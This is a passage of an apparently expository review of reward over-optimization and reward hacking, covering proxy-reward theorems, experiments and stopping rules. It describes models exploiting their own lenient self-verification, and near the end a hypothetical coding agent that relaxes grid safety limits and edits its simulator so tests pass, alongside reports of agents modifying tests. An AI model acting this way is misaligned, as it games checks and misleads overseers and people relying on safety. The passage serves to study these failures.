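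Fixing the labels does not guarantee that accuracy holds up if the attempts are fixed too. He and colleagues collected attempts at 1,024 problems once, rewarded them by majority vote and made 1,024 updates from them. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three competitions dropped to zero. The way the optimizer uses fixed labels can therefore determine whether optimizing the proxy harms the goal.

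The choice of problems also matters. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, the model kept improving for three passes and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on correct answers to the full set. They could identify the easy problems without knowing any answers, by checking how often the model gave the same answer. This fits Ding's theory, in which a shared preference has less effect on problems where the model is confident.

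He and colleagues see more promise in self-verification, where the model judges its own work. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was valid in response to a separate prompt. Accuracy continued to rise in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and ended higher than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Reward accuracy dipped at around update 200, as the model began to exploit its own lenient judgments, then recovered and stayed above one half.

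The paper is unclear about how the reward was computed. It describes the model's verdict as the proxy used in training, but it also says that a program with access to the true result computed the reward scores. If the program had supplied the training reward, the model would have been trained on correct answers, and the experiment would not test over-optimization. The dip in reward accuracy suggests that it did not, because a reward taken from the program could not have disagreed with the truth. The verdict was probably the reward, and the program only measured how often the verdict was right.

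On that reading, self-verification is another exception to the rise and fall, at least for the length of these runs. He and colleagues classify it as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving, but the model being trained still does the checking. Whether it worked also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The plain 1.7-billion-parameter model improved with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

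## Reward functions that leave out part of the goal

Optimizing a proxy can do harm even when the proxy measures something its developers want without error, because they also want other things. For example, a video site that maximizes advertising revenue may lose its users' goodwill. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimizing such a proxy must lower the goal. In their model, the goal rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the proxy counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once the optimizer has used up the spare resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

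### Attributes that share a budget

Suppose the goal is √a + √b, the proxy is √a, and a + b can't exceed 10. The world starts at a = 1 and b = 5, which leaves 4 units unused.

| Stage | a | b | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| The optimizer gives the unused units to a | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| It moves half of b to a | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.74 | 4.32 |
| It moves the rest of b to a | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

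The goal peaks when the spare units run out and ends below its starting value. Most of the damage comes late because each unit of b is worth more as b becomes scarcer. Losing the first half of b lowers the goal by 0.15, and losing the second half lowers it by 1.16.

The goal can keep rising after the spare units run out. If the world starts at a = 1 and b = 8, using the one spare unit on a raises the goal from 3.83 to 4.24. Moving units from b to a then raises it to 4.47 at a = b = 5, before it falls to 3.16. The goal starts to fall when another unit of a is worth less than the unit of b it replaces.

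In this example, a small lower limit on b would keep the goal from ending below its starting value. With a minimum of 0.01, the goal would end at 3.26, just above its start, and with a minimum of 1, it would end at 4. In both cases the goal would still fall from its peak.

If raising a doesn't require lowering b, the goal doesn't decline. Suppose each has its own limit of 5. The optimizer raises a to 5, gains nothing by lowering b, and leaves the goal at 4.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general version, in which the optimizer has to keep every omitted attribute at its initial value. Under that constraint, if the proxy values the remaining attributes as the goal does, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the goal.

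Competition alone doesn't always cause a decline either. If the goal is 2a + b, the proxy is a, and the budget is the original shared one, each unit moved from b to a adds 1 to the goal. The goal rises from 7 to 15 as the optimizer uses the spare units, then to its maximum of 20 as it moves units from b to a. Whether an omission does harm therefore depends on the goal and on which trade-offs are possible.

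### When every omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which pushing any incomplete proxy to its highest possible value drives the goal below any chosen level. The first is that, for every level of the goal, the possible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

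The goal 2a + b fails the condition on states, because a could grow and b could shrink forever without lowering the goal. The goal √a + √b can't fall without limit, because b can't go below zero. The goal −e^(−a) − e^(−b) meets both conditions, with the same budget of 10 and b allowed to go negative. It starts at −0.37 when a = 1 and b = 5. Maximizing a lowers it to about −148 if b can fall to −5, and to about −22,000 if b can fall to −10.

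The condition on states holds if each attribute has diminishing returns, the attributes contribute separately to the goal and to the use of resources, and every unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Diminishing returns here means that the amount an attribute adds to the goal per unit of resources it uses, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call its sensitivity, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

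Many things that people value do have diminishing returns. The assumption that every attribute competes with every other is harder to defend for machine learning, where one change can improve several attributes at once. A language model that learns to reason better may become both more accurate and more helpful. Hong and colleagues' image generators often improved on one attribute and got worse on another when trained on a single reward, but improved overall when trained on two.

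In one of the paper's examples, a system that recommends content has as its goal the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 and the others at 7, the total is 16. As the optimizer raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1. The harm is limited here because diversity and well-being don't go below zero.

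Developers can avoid the decline by replacing the proxy during optimization. In the first example, another unit of a initially adds about 0.50 to the goal and another unit of b adds about 0.22, so √a is a good proxy until a exceeds b. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy covering the most sensitive attributes improves the goal for small enough changes, provided that the optimizer doesn't waste resources. Without that condition, an optimizer could destroy any amount of b for a tiny gain in a, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

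This remedy requires the designer to know which attributes matter most at every stage, and that is much of the information the incomplete proxy lacks.

A proxy can also err by rewarding something that people value only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the true goal earns a large reward M, but the agent then has to spend a long time in an unrewarding state before it can try again. If that takes 100 steps, the agent earns about M/100 per step. If a proxy also gives M/20 per step for staying at an intermediate stage, the agent earns more by staying there forever and never reaching the goal. Fully optimizing this proxy therefore yields none of the true reward, even though the proxy's error at each step is only a twentieth of M.

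### Why almost any two reward functions can conflict

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and a stochastic policy leaves some choices to chance. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a policy's return is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards counted for less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If a proxy is unhackable, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the return under the goal.

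They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each cleaned room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose at random which rooms to clean.

This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random what to clean. Suppose that it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half of the time. It scores 0.5 on the proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, and 1.5 on the goal. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its proxy score rises from 0.5 to 1, but its goal score falls from 1.5 to 1.

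Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. When all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If two reward functions never conflict and neither is indifferent, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. An agent can mix these two by following the best one with some probability, such as 70%, and the worst one otherwise. If another policy matched the 70% mixture on the proxy but the 50% mixture on the goal, the 60% mixture would score lower than that policy on the proxy and higher on the goal, so the two reward functions would conflict. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture on both,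 so the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

The theorem still holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, and among policies that are nearly deterministic. The result changes if the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, such as all the deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function then has an unhackable proxy that doesn't score all the policies equally and isn't equivalent to the original. For example, a world with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and a proxy can safely treat exactly one pair of them as equally good.

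*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the result for finite sets by adding a condition. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. Without this condition, the result fails for a set of two policies. If the goal prefers one of them, a proxy that agrees is equivalent to the goal, one that disagrees is hackable, and one that is indifferent is only trivially unhackable. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, but finds no counterpart to the finite-set guarantee for them.

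These theorems have the kind of generality that Sohl-Dickstein claims, since they cover almost every goal, proxy and environment of this type. But they prove only that some change improves the proxy while harming the goal, not that an optimizer will make that change. The harm may also be negligible, because two reward functions can be hackable even when the proxy's error always lies within a narrow range.

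Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, the goal and proxy conflict even if training would never find the policy that scores high on the goal and low on the proxy. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their later conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is stronger than these caveats support, and they note that developers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

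*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower test that comes closer to what developers need to know. It applies the same definition to only two policies, the optimized one and a reference policy, so the proxy fails only if the optimized policy scores higher than the reference on the proxy and lower on the goal.

### How often the goal falls in sampled environments

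Whether optimizers take the harmful path is a question for experiments. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated a large number of small environments and recorded how often the goal fell. They used four kinds:

- Grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, which the agent crosses one step at a time.
- Grids with a cliff along one edge, where the agent may slip and fall.
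- Environments with up to 512 states and random transitions between them.
- Branching trees, in which each action leads to a different branch.

For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random and set a random share of the values to zero. One served as the goal, and they blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, which ranged from close to the goal to almost unrelated to it.

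They controlled optimization pressure by adding randomness to the agent's choices and then reducing it until the policy was nearly optimal for the proxy. This measure of pressure doesn't depend on what happens to the goal, so weak optimization can't easily explain the runs in which performance on the goal didn't decline.

Karwowski and colleagues optimized the wrong reward almost completely in 30,400 cases, and the goal declined from its peak in 19.3% of them. They call the effect "common (albeit not universal)", which is fairer than their section heading, "Goodharting is pervasive in reinforcement learning", since about four in five cases showed no decline.

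The declines were also mostly small. The researchers counted a decline of any size, on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 0 on the goal and the best scores 1. They measured the distance between goal and proxy as an angle, which is 0° when the two rank all policies identically and 90° when they are unrelated. In a separate set of runs on random environments, their fitted line gives an average decline of about 0.016 at 57° and 0.03 at 90°, counting runs without a decline as zero. The angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the decline (a correlation of 0.29). With more distant proxies, performance on the goal also tended to peak at lower optimization pressure.

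Other features of the environment mattered less. Declines were slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to distant rewards, and the number of states made no significant difference. If that holds beyond a few hundred states, small environments are a reasonable guide to the declines in larger ones.

The 19.3% figure is not an estimate for real proxies, because it depends on the mix of proxies. Random blends include some that are nearly identical to the goal and seldom do harm. People also don't choose reward functions at random. They leave out what they forget or can't measure, and those omissions may do more or less harm than random differences.

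### Why the goal turns at an edge

Karwowski and colleagues explain the declines geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. Together, the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Every reward function is linear on this shape, so it increases fastest in one fixed direction. An optimizer moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a face, then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

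A two-dimensional example shows how progress on the goal can reverse. Suppose that policies are points (x, y) with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and 2x + y ≤ 6, and that the proxy is x + y. An optimizer starting at (1, 1) moves diagonally until it reaches the edge 2x + y = 6 at (2, 2). It can still raise the proxy by moving along the edge, losing one unit of x for every two units of y it gains, until it reaches the corner (0, 6).

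| | Start (1, 1) | Edge (2, 2) | Corner (0, 6) | Angle between goal and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, x + y | 2 | 4 | 6 | |
| Goal, if it is x | 1 | 2 | 0 | 45° |
| Goal, if it is x + 0.6y | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 14° |
| Goal, if it is y | 1 | 2 | 6 | 45° |

The goal x rises and then falls below its starting value, while the goals x + 0.6y and y keep rising. If the goal and proxy point less than 90° apart, both rise until the optimizer reaches an edge. After that, the goal can fall only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the direction perpendicular to the edge, which is 18.4° here. Even then, the goal may keep rising, as y does, if it lies on the side towards which the edge deflects the optimizer. This helps explain why the angle between goal and proxy predicted the size of the declines so weakly.

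In a shape with many faces, the optimizer may change direction many times. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the way. Later stretches of the path therefore point further from the proxy's direction, which makes a decline in the goal more likely as optimization continues, though never certain.

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. If the angle between goal and proxy is at most θ, the goal can't fall as long as the ratio of the proxy's gain per unit of distance to its gain in the steepest direction is at least sin θ. In the example, this ratio is 1 on the way to the edge and 0.316 (the sine of 18.4°) along it. A developer who knew only that θ was at most 45° would stop at (2, 2), since 0.316 is less than sin 45°, or 0.707. That is the best place to stop if the goal is x, but it gives up two thirds of the achievable value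 if the goal is y.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost, on average, about 10% of the goal's value in random environments, 20% in trees, 30% on ordinary grids and 44% on grids with a cliff. Even among runs in which the goal would have declined, the fitted line suggests that stopping saved more than it lost only when the decline exceeded about a fifth of the full range. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the developer sets that limit too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

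### Hand-built proxies and abrupt declines

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested more realistic proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Skalse and colleagues report that the three researchers built flawed rewards by hand for several environments, and that optimizing these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. That share is much higher than 19.3%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because nine settings are few and researchers who set out to study flawed rewards don't pick the flaws at random. Still, optimizing the flawed rewards didn't lead to reward hacking in the other four settings.

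In some of their curves, the proxy and the goal rose together for a time, and then the goal suddenly collapsed while the proxy continued to rise. One possible geometric reason is that an optimizer changes direction abruptly when it reaches an edge. Karwowski and colleagues observed something similar in a world with two states and two actions, where a proxy slightly further from the goal led the optimizer to a different corner.

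An agent can also discover a new way to raise its score. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to turn cartwheels, which raised its performance so far beyond earlier results that it broke the simulator. A developer who tests a proxy with weak agents may see no decline in performance on the goal, because those agents can't yet do what would raise the proxy score without serving the goal.

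A more capable agent also visits situations where nobody has checked the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies proxies that correlate with the goal only in situations that a reference policy visits. If the proxy and the goal each have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and their correlation is r, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the goal has improved when the proxy's gain is more than √(1 − r²) × √χ². Here χ² measures the distance between the new policy and the reference. It is the average under the reference of (p/q − 1)², where p and q are the shares of time that the new policy and the reference spend in each situation.

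This is another form of the stopping rule, because a correlation r is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − r²) is its sine. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.5 standard deviations guarantees an improvement if χ² is 1, but not if χ² is 4. If the agent learns to spend all its time in a situation where the reference policy spent one millionth of its time, χ² is about a million. The guarantee then requires a proxy gain of more than 436 standard deviations, so in practice the correlation provides no information about whether the goal has improved.

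### Too little information about the goal

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the goal a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to optimize it safely. In their model, a designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy reward and the true reward depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

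The paper compares this agent with one that knows nothing about the goal or the environment. An untrained robot falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursued an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to achieve that objective, and most of what people value would probably be lost. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between these two cases.

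Their theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold. A simplified version from the paper shows where the number comes from. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, worth 1, and that all others are worth 0. Only one outcome in a million is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which ones those will be. We can picture this as a million different menus, one of which the agent will face. To achieve a safe outcome half of the time, the proxy must contain enough information to choose well from every menu. Per menu, this takes at least

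0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits,

so the proxy needs about 4 million bits. With less information, the capable agent ends up below the threshold, although an agent that acted at random might have stayed above it.

Four million bits is only half a megabyte. A judge's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, about 13 times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset. That is expensive but not impossible, and a reward model can also use what it learned from pre-training text. But Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

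These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But people generalize, so someone who objects to one blackout will object to others, whatever the computer logs look like. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues therefore group outcomes so that all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that this barely reduces the information required, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

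The bound is much lower if outcomes in the same group are instead attainable independently of each other. With a million outcomes in each group, the chance that a given group contains at least one attainable outcome is about 63%, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6. Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe proxy needs an impractical amount of information.

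The theorem also assumes that the value of outcomes is independent of what the agent can attain. This assumption could fail in either direction, because people have shaped much of the world to make good outcomes easier to reach, but some kinds of damage are easy too. Finally, the theorem assumes, plausibly, that the present world is far better than what a powerful optimizer with an arbitrary objective would produce.

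The paper's example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Marklund and colleagues compare this to recent reports of coding agents that modify tests to raise their scores, and cite *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026), a benchmark that measures how prone language models are to exploiting test cases. Such behaviour shows that current agents exploit flawed proxies, but a falsified test result is much less serious than a catastrophe.

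Limiting the agent's capability can make even a poor proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues model this with a penalty on KL divergence from the uninformed policies. They prove that, however few bits the designer can provide, there is a proxy and a level of optimization pressure that do better than no optimization, as long as some uninformed policies are better than others. At very low pressure, the change in the goal is roughly the pressure multiplied by the covariance between proxy and goal across the initial policies. A proxy with a positive covariance therefore improves the goal at first, however little information it contains, while one with a negative covariance does harm from the start.

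The results on catastrophe also apply only if the proxy stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep correcting the proxy while they watch the agent act, and that the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open how much this would reduce the risk. They also leave open whether the results apply to models that developers train for a limited time and then deploy with fixed weights, since such models may not be maximizing any reward when people use them.
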